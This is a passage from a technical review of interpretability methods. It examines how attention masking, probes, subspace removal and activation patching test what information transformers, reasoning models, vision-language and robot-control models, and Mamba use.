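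### What the probes find

Sharma and colleagues describe all three variables as decodable, but the evidence varies in strength. They trained their probes on the output of layer 1, the last vector before the prediction head. In a base model, the depth probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at 0.67 and explained 44% of its variance. In the harder versions, the predictions explained 71% to 89%.

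The distance probe estimated how far apart two tokens are in the tree formed by the nesting. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and its errors were larger than those from always guessing the average. A probe for the top bracket's type was right every time. This is almost guaranteed, because the prediction head has to predict the correct closing bracket from the same vector.

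### Masking the matching opener

In the harder versions, the reading position gives 98.3% to 99.0% of its layer-1 attention to the top of the stack. Masking this connection lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average, while masking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

| Bracket types | Maximum depth | Intact | Masked | Guessing the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
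| 30 | 14 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 18 | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The masked models do about as well as guessing. The mask left two other routes open, a direct one in layer 0 and an indirect one through relay tokens, but neither was enough to preserve the answer.

The random control is weak because cutting a typical connection barely changes the remaining attention weights, whereas cutting one with 98.5% of the attention multiplies them by about 67. The control's 0.014 drop in accuracy may also come just from random draws that happened to pick the top of the stack. A reading position can attend to about 70 positions on average, so unless the code excluded the top of the stack, a random draw would pick it about 1.4% of the time, which alone would lower accuracy by about 0.014.

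A thoroughly broken model would also score near chance, so it would help to know whether the masked models still give closing brackets as a group their usual probability and fail only to predict which type of bracket it should be.

### Where patching recovers the answer

Activation patching provides separate evidence. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket and kept the cases where the model then predicted the wrong closing bracket. They restored the reading position's vector from the clean run at five points: after the embedding and after each attention and MLP sublayer. Restoring it recovered almost nothing before layer-1 attention and 100% after it.

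As the paper notes in its appendix, the architecture guarantees the 100%, because no later sublayer brings in information from other positions. The zero after the embedding is also guaranteed, because the reading position has the same token in both runs.

The results after layer 0 are the informative ones, because the reading position could already attend to the opener in that layer. Restoring that position's vector still did not help. Together with the masking result, this is good evidence that the bracket type reaches the reading position in layer 1. But changing a bracket's type does not change depth or distance, so this experiment cannot test whether the models use either of them.

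### Removing a subspace

To test depth and distance, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions that the probes had found. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the new vector is

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

For example, if the vector is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2, so the removal subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). After the removal, a linear probe that relied only on that direction would give the same output for every input.

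Elazar and colleagues made this approach widely known with amnesic probing, the method they used in their BERT experiments. They removed each property in rounds, training a new linear classifier on what remained each time, until no classifier beat guessing the most common answer. If removing an equal number of random directions hurt performance at least as much, they concluded that they had no evidence that the model used the property. They also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, to see whether the missing property explained the drop in performance.

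The method assumes that erasure removes only the target property, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Repeated removal often removes other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares it with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table shows BERT's word prediction accuracy after the removal of information about each word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

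| Method | Projections | Targeted removal | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Both of the more precise methods did give such evidence. A model may therefore use a property even when random removal does more damage.

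The bracket models produced the same pattern with much smaller subspaces. The table shows the change in accuracy for a base model.

| Dimensions removed, of 64 | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing the depth direction also did not hurt performance in the harder versions. Sharma and colleagues argue that the sweep rules out a distance code spread over many dimensions. The first three rows do show that the probe's main directions are not needed at this point in the network. The results for 16 and 32 dimensions are much less clear because they vary so much between runs. They average −0.316 and −0.458, with a spread of about ±0.45, which suggests that removal ruined some runs and barely affected others.

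### Why the removal could miss depth

The researchers trained the probes on the output of layer 1 and appear to have removed the directions there as well. By that point, the model has already found the opener and copied its type. Only the prediction head remains, and it does not need the depth to choose between ")" and "]".

A known algorithm shows why this matters. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a two-layer transformer that Yao and colleagues designed by hand for this kind of task:

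1. The first attention layer counts opening brackets minus closing brackets to get the depth at each position.
2. The first MLP turns each depth into its own vector, perpendicular to the vectors for other depths.
3. The second attention layer uses these vectors as queries and keys to find the most recent opening bracket at the same depth.

This model needs depth to work, but it would still choose the correct closing bracket if someone erased depth from its final vector. The removal test would therefore wrongly suggest that the model doesn't need depth. It is unknown whether the trained models use this algorithm, but the test could not have detected it if they did.

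Long-distance accuracy would also not show whether a model had lost the ability to decide between opening and closing a bracket. A model could use depth for this decision, because in the training data a string at maximum depth must continue with a closing bracket, and a string with no open brackets cannot.

The removal test also gives an implausible result for the top bracket's type, which the models clearly need. Erasing a direction for the type from the residual stream did far less harm than the mask. The prediction head gets the type from the residual stream, where attention writes it, so Sharma and colleagues' interpretation that the models use the top of the stack in the attention pattern "rather than the residual stream" seems unlikely. More likely, the models store the 20 or more types along many directions, so removing one leaves enough to tell them apart.

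Removing depth information from the final vector can have a large effect when the prediction head needs it. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer models on strings that interleave several independent bracket sequences. At each position, the model lists every token that could come next. A closing bracket is allowed only if its own stack's depth is above zero, so the list depends directly on depth.

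With six bracket types, removing the main direction of a depth probe reduced the share of fully correct strings to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Because Singh reran only the prediction head, the result shows that the head uses depth but does not show how the earlier layers use it.

A better test of Sharma and colleagues' models would remove depth at every position before layer-1 attention, then run the rest of the model. The researcher would also have to check that depth was gone. Elazar and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points.

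### Queries and keys

One appendix experiment comes closer to this test. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) shows that attention scores are high when features in the query and key align. Sharma and colleagues passed the probe directions through the query and key matrices, removed the resulting directions from the queries and keys, and recomputed the attention weights.

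| Dimensions removed | Change in attention to the top of the stack |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.778 |
| 16 | −0.816 |
| 32 | −0.890 |

Attention to the opener had been close to 1, so this drop removed most of it. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also caused a large drop. Keeping only these directions was also harmful, so they are not enough by themselves.

Removing eight dimensions of the distance subspace from the residual stream lowered accuracy by only 0.015, but removing eight probe-aligned dimensions from the queries and keys cut the attention on which the answer depends by more than three quarters. The probe directions therefore contribute to finding the opener's position, which undercuts the claim that they are irrelevant to the computation.

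But the experiment does not show that the model finds the opener by using distance. The probes learned their directions from the output of layer 1, but layer 1 computes its queries and keys from the output of layer 0, where the same directions may carry different information. Sharma and colleagues also measured attention rather than accuracy, and they report no random control for this test, although random removal had been so damaging in the residual stream.

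*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) handles a similar intervention more carefully. It removes a direction from the keys of image tokens and compares the effect with that of removing a random direction. For one edit, it also moves the keys to the median value along the direction instead of zero. In one of its models, the image keys point away from the direction, so zero would be abnormally high.

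### Subspaces trained to have an effect

Since a probe's directions can miss what the model uses, a researcher might instead train a subspace to change the output as much as possible. This can overstate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied interventions that copy one direction of a vector from one run into another. If the two runs' vectors differ by $\Delta$, and the gradient $w$ measures how the output responds to small changes, then copying along a unit direction $d$ has an effect of approximately

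$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Copying the whole vector has an effect of about $w \cdot \Delta$. In one of their examples, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so this effect is 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.21, because it also moves the vector by 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the two runs do not differ. Copying the rest of the difference would reverse that movement and have an effect of −0.21. Copying part of the vector can therefore have a larger effect than copying all of it, without isolating the variable any better.

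Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction on the vector just before the output and found this excess in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. In the median case for each model, the trained direction had 1.6 to 3.0 times the effect of the whole vector. When they changed only the training objective, to match the whole vector's effect, the trained direction's effect was typically within 3% of it. Inside six smaller models, trained directions also changed the output at 4,300 of 18,221 sites where copying the whole vector had no significant positive effect.

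The tests behind these figures did not include removal, so the figures do not carry over to it. The bracket study also trained its probes to predict depth and distance and did not reward them for changing the model's answer, so this kind of inflation does not explain its results. It would matter in a follow-up that trained the subspaces to change the answer. As a remedy, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting the effect of copying the whole vector at the same site. In the bracket models, restoring the reading position's whole vector before layer-1 attention recovers almost nothing, so if a trained direction recovered the answer there, the training would be the likely reason.

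### Other seeds and subject–verb agreement

Which layer makes the transfer depends on the random seed that sets a model's starting weights. Most of the bracket models that Sharma and colleagues trained used layer 1 to find the opener, but one used layer 0 and reached similar accuracy. A claim about layer 1 therefore applies to particular trained models, not to the task. Wen, Li and colleagues also studied bracket languages in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), and criticized attempts to infer a model's algorithm from individual parts, such as its attention patterns.

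The same variation appeared in a small test on English. Sharma and colleagues trained four models of the same design on template sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject, with up to three distracting nouns between them, as in "the keys beside the cabinet". Each model was at least 99.2% accurate. In three of them, masking the connection from the final position to the subject in layer 1 lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to the level of guessing between singular and plural.

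In the fourth, masking layer 1 alone did not destroy performance, because part of the subject information arrived through layer 0. Masking both layers did. Sharma and colleagues take this to confirm that the mechanism is concentrated in a single layer, but a joint mask cannot show that. Their reading would be right if masking layer 0 alone were as harmful as masking both, but if it were harmless, either layer would be enough for the task.

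They also say that their other two findings hold in English, but they give little evidence. For localization, they report a recovery of 0 after the embedding and 1 after layer-1 attention. Both values are guaranteed and would be the same even if the information arrived in layer 0. For the gap between decodability and use, they report only how well probes predict the subject's number and the count of distracting nouns. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) had already described the missing step, which is to erase the information and measure whether agreement gets worse.

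### What the evidence supports

The bracket study establishes one of the four kinds of claim that a mask can be taken to support, the claim about the direct connection. It also gives good evidence about what information the connection carries, because changing only the opener's type changed the answer. It does not establish how the model represents the stack, or rule out that the model uses depth or distance to find the top of it.

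In these two-layer transformers, predicting a distant closing bracket requires direct attention to the matching opener, usually in layer 1, and this attention supplies the bracket's type. Removing a few depth-associated or distance-associated directions from the final vector does not affect that prediction. Whether the models use depth or distance earlier, to locate the opener, remains untested.

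## Masking in reasoning traces, multimodal models and models without standard attention

The bracket models read a short string and predict one token, so a researcher can mask one attention connection and check one answer. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, and each becomes input for the next. Image and robot-control models read hundreds of image tokens alongside the text. Some newer language models have layers with no softmax attention weights.

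### Masking one sentence of a reasoning trace

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested which earlier sentences of a reasoning trace each later sentence depends on. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces average 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

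For each sentence, they ran the model on the finished trace again and blocked every later token from attending to that sentence, in all layers and heads. At each later token, they compared the next-token probabilities with and without the mask using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. They measured the effect on a later sentence by averaging the logarithm of this divergence over that later sentence's tokens.

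In one trace, the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20. Sentence 12 introduces a check of this answer, sentence 32 converts the number to decimal (419,430), and sentence 43 gives the resulting count of 19 digits. Sentence 65 contains the question of why the answers differ, and sentence 66 gives a possible explanation, that leading zeros do not count. Masking showed strong links from sentence 12 to 43 and 66, and from 43 to 65. Bogdan and colleagues interpret these links as a tentative circuit for self-correction.

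Masking a sentence does not remove its influence on text the model has already written. Sentence 33 repeats the number 419,430, so the number is still available to later sentences when sentence 32 is masked. The mask does close the relay routes described earlier, because no later token can read the masked sentence, so the text itself is the only remaining route. The method therefore measures how much later sentences depend on a sentence beyond what the text in between already repeats.

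### Agreement with resampling

To check the masking scores, Bogdan and colleagues compared them with a second measure that needs no access to the model's internals. They had the model continue the trace 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. They defined the sentence's influence on a later one as the chance that the later sentence, or a close paraphrase, appears when the first sentence is kept, minus the chance that it appears when the model writes something different in the first sentence's place.

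The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces. The rank correlation averaged 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27) overall and 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40) for sentences fewer than five apart. Even two sound measures would not agree perfectly here, because resampling estimates are noisy. They also include indirect effects, since a different sentence changes the text that follows.

The masking scores are related to what the model would write, but only weakly. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks, and 0.34 for about 12%. Scores on both measures probably fall as sentences get farther apart, which would produce some correlation even if neither measure identified the right sentences. Shuffling the scores among pairs that are equally far apart would show how much of the correlation is due to distance.

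The correlation also provides little evidence about individual links. The main links in the binary-digit example span 14 to 54 sentences, well outside the range where the measures agreed best. These links are hypotheses, and the first test would be the resampling score for the same pair of sentences. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that masking a whole sentence makes the model process information in a way it never did in training.

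### Scoring a fixed text

Masking takes one forward pass per sentence, or about 144 for an average trace, while resampling every sentence 100 times would take about 14,400 continuations. Masking also measures something different from resampling, because the model processes the original words up to each point, including words it might not have generated under the mask.

Suppose a mask makes the model likely to start a sentence with "Wait" instead of "So". The fixed text supplies "So" anyway. If the rest of the sentence is as predictable as before, the average effect is small, even though the model would have written something different if it had been writing freely. Conversely, a mask may make a particular calculation in the fixed text much less likely, even though a model writing freely would recompute the missing number and reach the same answer.

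Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also score a fixed text, but they delete a sentence instead of masking it. Their method, AttriCoT, reruns the model on the shortened text and records the average log probability per token of every later sentence. In its basic form, without regularization, the influence of sentence $\tau$ on sentence $t$ is

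$$\beta_{\tau,t} = \bar{\ell}_t(\text{full text}) - \bar{\ell}_t(\text{text without } \tau)$$

where $\bar{\ell}_t$ is that average for sentence $t$. An extended version also deletes pairs of sentences and fits a linear model to all the results.

Deleting a sentence gives the model an ordinary, though perhaps disjointed, sequence of tokens, but shifts the position of everything after the gap. Masking the sentence keeps the positions but creates attention patterns that the model never produces by itself. KL divergence also detects changes that the log probability of the word in the trace misses. For example, that word may have a probability of 0.6 with or without the earlier sentence, while the other 0.4 moves from one alternative to another. But the change in log probability has a sign, so it shows whether a sentence made a later one more or less likely.

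To compare the methods, Wei and colleagues deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest, up to a fifth of the preceding text, and measured how much the log probability of the later sentence fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better of two versions of the masking method, depending on the model. On a set of logic puzzles, the difference ranged from slightly below zero to about 4%.

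This test favors AttriCoT because both use the same operation and metric. It shows that AttriCoT predicts the effect of deletions better than masking does, but not that masking is worse at finding the sentences the model attends to when it generates later ones.

### Masking the question while the model writes

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, applied a mask while the model wrote freely. Their prompt contains a mathematics question followed by a prewritten statement, in the model's voice, that it has finished thinking. This is meant to make the model answer at once, but it often reasons anyway, especially on hard problems. Qwen3-32B did so on 2% of GSM8K questions and 60% of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

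In these cases, the last prompt token had attended more to the question. To test whether attention to the question contributes to the reasoning, Zhu and colleagues reran the cases and blocked every newly generated token from attending to the question, in all layers and heads. They rescaled the remaining attention weights, which has the same effect on each head as masking before the softmax.

| Model | GSM8K: stopped reasoning | Of these, correct | MATH500: stopped reasoning | Of these, correct |
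|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 47 of 349 | 16 | 25 of 382 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 of 30 | 3 | 4 of 84 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19 of 74 | 15 | 11 of 254 | 6 |

The mask never stopped the reasoning on the competition problems, and it did so in only 111 of 1,173 cases on the other two sets. The models therefore rarely need direct attention to the question to keep reasoning.

A mask applied only during generation doesn't affect the first word of the response, and prompt tokens after the question, here the ready-made thought, can still pass on the question's content. Some of that content must have reached the response this way, because the models correctly answered 34 of the 71 GSM8K questions in the table without visible reasoning and without attending to the question during generation.

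Zhu and colleagues take the many wrong answers as a sign that the suppressed reasoning was often useful. But the mask removed access to the question as well as the reasoning, and either loss could cause an error. Preventing the same models from reasoning while leaving the question readable would separate the two effects. Masking an equally long part of the instructions would show whether the disturbance alone can stop the reasoning.

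### Irrelevant images: errors repaired and answers broken

In models that process images, the source is usually a group of hundreds of tokens. Information from these tokens can reach both the text and the other images, as in the video and vision-language experiments on sufficiency. *Back to the Question* therefore compared four masks at layers 9 to 17, including the two described earlier, on its prompts with five irrelevant images.

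The table shows the errors each mask repaired, out of 2,323, and the correct answers it broke, out of 4,118.

| Connections cut | Errors repaired | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| All later tokens reading the irrelevant images | 56% | 5% |
| Text tokens reading the irrelevant images | 47% | 5% |
| Image tokens reading anything before them | 10% | 57% |
| Last position reading the irrelevant images | 3% | 2% |

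The groups differ in size, so the percentages alone can mislead. The text mask repaired about 1,090 answers and broke about 200. The mask on the last position repaired about 70 and broke about 80, so it had almost no net effect. The third mask repaired about 230 and broke more than 2,300. One wrong choice was enough to break an answer, because an answer counted as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation of the answer options.

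The first mask also repaired 92% of the errors that the text mask repaired, so the two mostly undo the same harm. The third mask copies an existing method for keeping images separate. The damage it causes does not show that the model needs to exchange information between images, because the mask cuts image tokens off from everything before them, probably including the attention sink at the start of the prompt.

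Another control changes the input instead of the connections. Adding five images makes the prompt much longer, which might hurt performance whatever the images show. Replacing them with black images of the same size keeps the number of tokens the same. Averaged over three models, five black images lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 13.3 for real ones, so most of the loss comes from what the images show.

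### Robot control: prompt processing and action generation

Shi and colleagues masked attention in models that produce robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. They treated prompt processing, where image and text tokens exchange information, separately from action generation, where action tokens use the result.

The mask for the first stage depends on the architecture. In π0.5, image and text tokens can attend to each other, so the mask blocks attention in both directions. In OpenVLA, tokens attend only to earlier tokens and the image comes first, so the mask blocks the prompt from attending to the image. The first-stage results are therefore not directly comparable between the two models.

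The table shows how often π0.5 completed two sets of simulated tasks when a mask covered all layers. Each figure comes from 200 attempts.

| Connections cut | Long tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Image and text reading each other | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Actions reading text | 39.0% | 96.5% |
| Both of the above | 71.5% | 10.5% |
| Actions reading images | 0.0% | 4.0% |

On the long tasks, masking the exchange between image and text reduced success to zero, but adding a second mask raised it to 71.5%, so most of these tasks do not require the exchange. A likely explanation is that text tokens that have not attended to the image carry unusual vectors, which disrupt the actions until the second mask blocks them. With both masks, the instruction should have almost no way to reach the actions, so the images alone seem to be enough for most of the long tasks.

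On the goal tasks, however, cutting the actions off from the text did no harm, and cutting the exchange was just as damaging with the second mask as without it. This suggests that the image tokens pick up the instruction during prompt processing and pass it on to the actions.

Even the category "text" was too broad, because it combined the instruction with a start marker and a newline. On the long tasks, hiding only the instruction from the actions lowered success by 7.5 percentage points, while hiding only the start marker and newline lowered it by 36. Much of the 54.5-point loss from hiding all the text therefore seems to have little to do with the instruction's wording.

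In OpenVLA, removing the prompt's access to the image reduced success to zero on all four sets of tasks. Hiding the image only from the action tokens reduced success on a set of spatial tasks from 75.5% to 44%, so the prompt tokens had evidently gathered some of the image information that the actions needed. As a control, hiding the newline from the action tokens reduced success by only 0.4 points on average.

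The all-layer masks identified which pathways mattered, and the single-layer and window masks described earlier then narrowed down the layers. Each movement changes what the cameras see next, so small errors can build up until the attempt fails. With either kind of mask, a success rate of zero therefore does not mean that every predicted movement was badly wrong. Comparing the predicted movements on recorded images, with and without the mask, would measure the mask's immediate effect.

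### Finding a connection in Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a fixed-size state instead of giving each token direct access to all earlier ones. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) adapts the knockout of Geva and colleagues to two generations of Mamba. It relies on earlier work showing that the state update contains an implicit table of connections between tokens.

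For one feature of the input, let $u_r$ be its value at position $r$, $z_r$ the state and $y_r$ the output. Apart from a shift in how one numbers the states, the layer computes

$$z_r = A_r z_{r-1} + B_r u_r, \qquad y_r = C_r z_r$$

$A_r$ determines how much of the old state survives, $B_r$ how the new input enters it, and $C_r$ how the output reads it. All three can depend on the current token. Substituting the first equation into itself until it reaches the first token gives

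$$y_r = \sum_{c=1}^{r} T_{rc}\,u_c, \qquad T_{rc} = C_r\,A_r A_{r-1}\cdots A_{c+1}\,B_c$$

Like an attention weight, the coefficient $T_{rc}$ determines how much the output at position $r$ takes from the input at position $c$. To cut the connection, the researcher sets $T_{rc}$ to zero for every feature in the chosen layers.

Suppose the state is a single number, the inputs are 4, 1 and 2, every $A$ is 0.5, and every $B$ and $C$ is 1. The states are 4, 3 and 3.5, and the outputs are the same. The third output is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.5. Cutting its connection to the first input reduces it to 2.5 and leaves the second output at 3. Keeping the first input out of the state would also change the second output, from 3 to 1. Arnab Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau used a broader intervention of this kind in 2024, blocking a token from all later ones.

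The coefficients do not have to sum to one, so the cut does not rescale the others. The cut resembles setting an attention weight to zero after the softmax.

The cut does not block Mamba's short convolution, which runs before the state update and mixes each token with the few before it, usually over four positions. In "Beats Music is owned by", the convolution carries some information directly from "Music" to "by". Using prompts with more words between the subject and the last position could reduce this direct transfer. Endy and colleagues note that their method does not cover the convolution or the gates that scale each token's output.

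### Factual recall in Mamba

Endy and colleagues tested 672 factual prompts that all their main models completed correctly, using windows of nine layers. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2, the probability of the right answer fell clearly when they cut the last position off from the subject in the later middle layers. Geva and colleagues found the same in transformers.

The other connections differed between the models. GPT-2 depended on the relation words in early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in later ones. Only GPT-2 was sensitive to losing the first token. This fits the usual account of attention sinks, since Mamba has no weights that must add up to one.

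Window size mattered more in small models. Masks spanning nine layers did much more damage in the smallest models, where nine layers are 37.5% of the total. With narrower windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones.

In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last position's connection to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer, and the reason is still unknown. In Mamba-1, the probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. The connection may normally suppress the right answer, or cutting it may make the model more confident in whatever answer it already favored. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it used only prompts where the correct answer was already the top prediction. Repeating it on prompts that the models get wrong would distinguish them.

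Endy and colleagues also divided the features by how quickly their state decays. Cutting the subject's connection only in the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting it in all of them, while cutting it in the fastest third had little effect. Much of this is expected from the formula for $T_{rc}$, because features that decay quickly have almost no distant connection to cut. Over five steps, a feature that keeps 90% of its state per step retains 59% of the original, and one that keeps 10% retains 0.001%.

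### Linear-attention layers and hybrid models

Linear attention also dispenses with the softmax and can store earlier tokens in a running state. Some recent models combine it with standard attention. Qwen3.5, one of the models in which Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of negation, has both kinds of layer. They adapted their swaps between paired prompts to its linear layers, and a small change turns the adapted method into a knockout:

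1. Run the layer normally and save its queries, keys, gates and the scale it uses to normalize the output.
2. Repeat the calculation with the same queries, keys and gates, but with every value vector set to zero except those of the source tokens.
3. Apply the saved scale to the result at the reading position.
4. Subtract that result from the layer's normal output at the reading position. (For patching, also add the corresponding contribution from the paired prompt.)

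The second step works because the output before normalization is a weighted sum of the value vectors. The keys have to stay the same because in some designs they also control how much of the old state each new token erases. Using the saved scale makes the parts add up to the whole. For example, if two groups contribute 3 and 1 and the layer divides their total by 4, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, whereas normalizing each group separately would give 1 and 1.

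As in Mamba, a local convolution comes first, and Yoon and colleagues separated the value vectors after that convolution, so the vector at "is" may already contain information from "Music". An experiment that masks the subject should be repeated with the next few tokens masked too, and with a control mask of the same width elsewhere.

In a hybrid model, the mask also has to cover both the standard attention layers and the linear layers. If a researcher masks only the standard attention layers, the same information can still reach the reading position through the linear layers, so unchanged performance would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.
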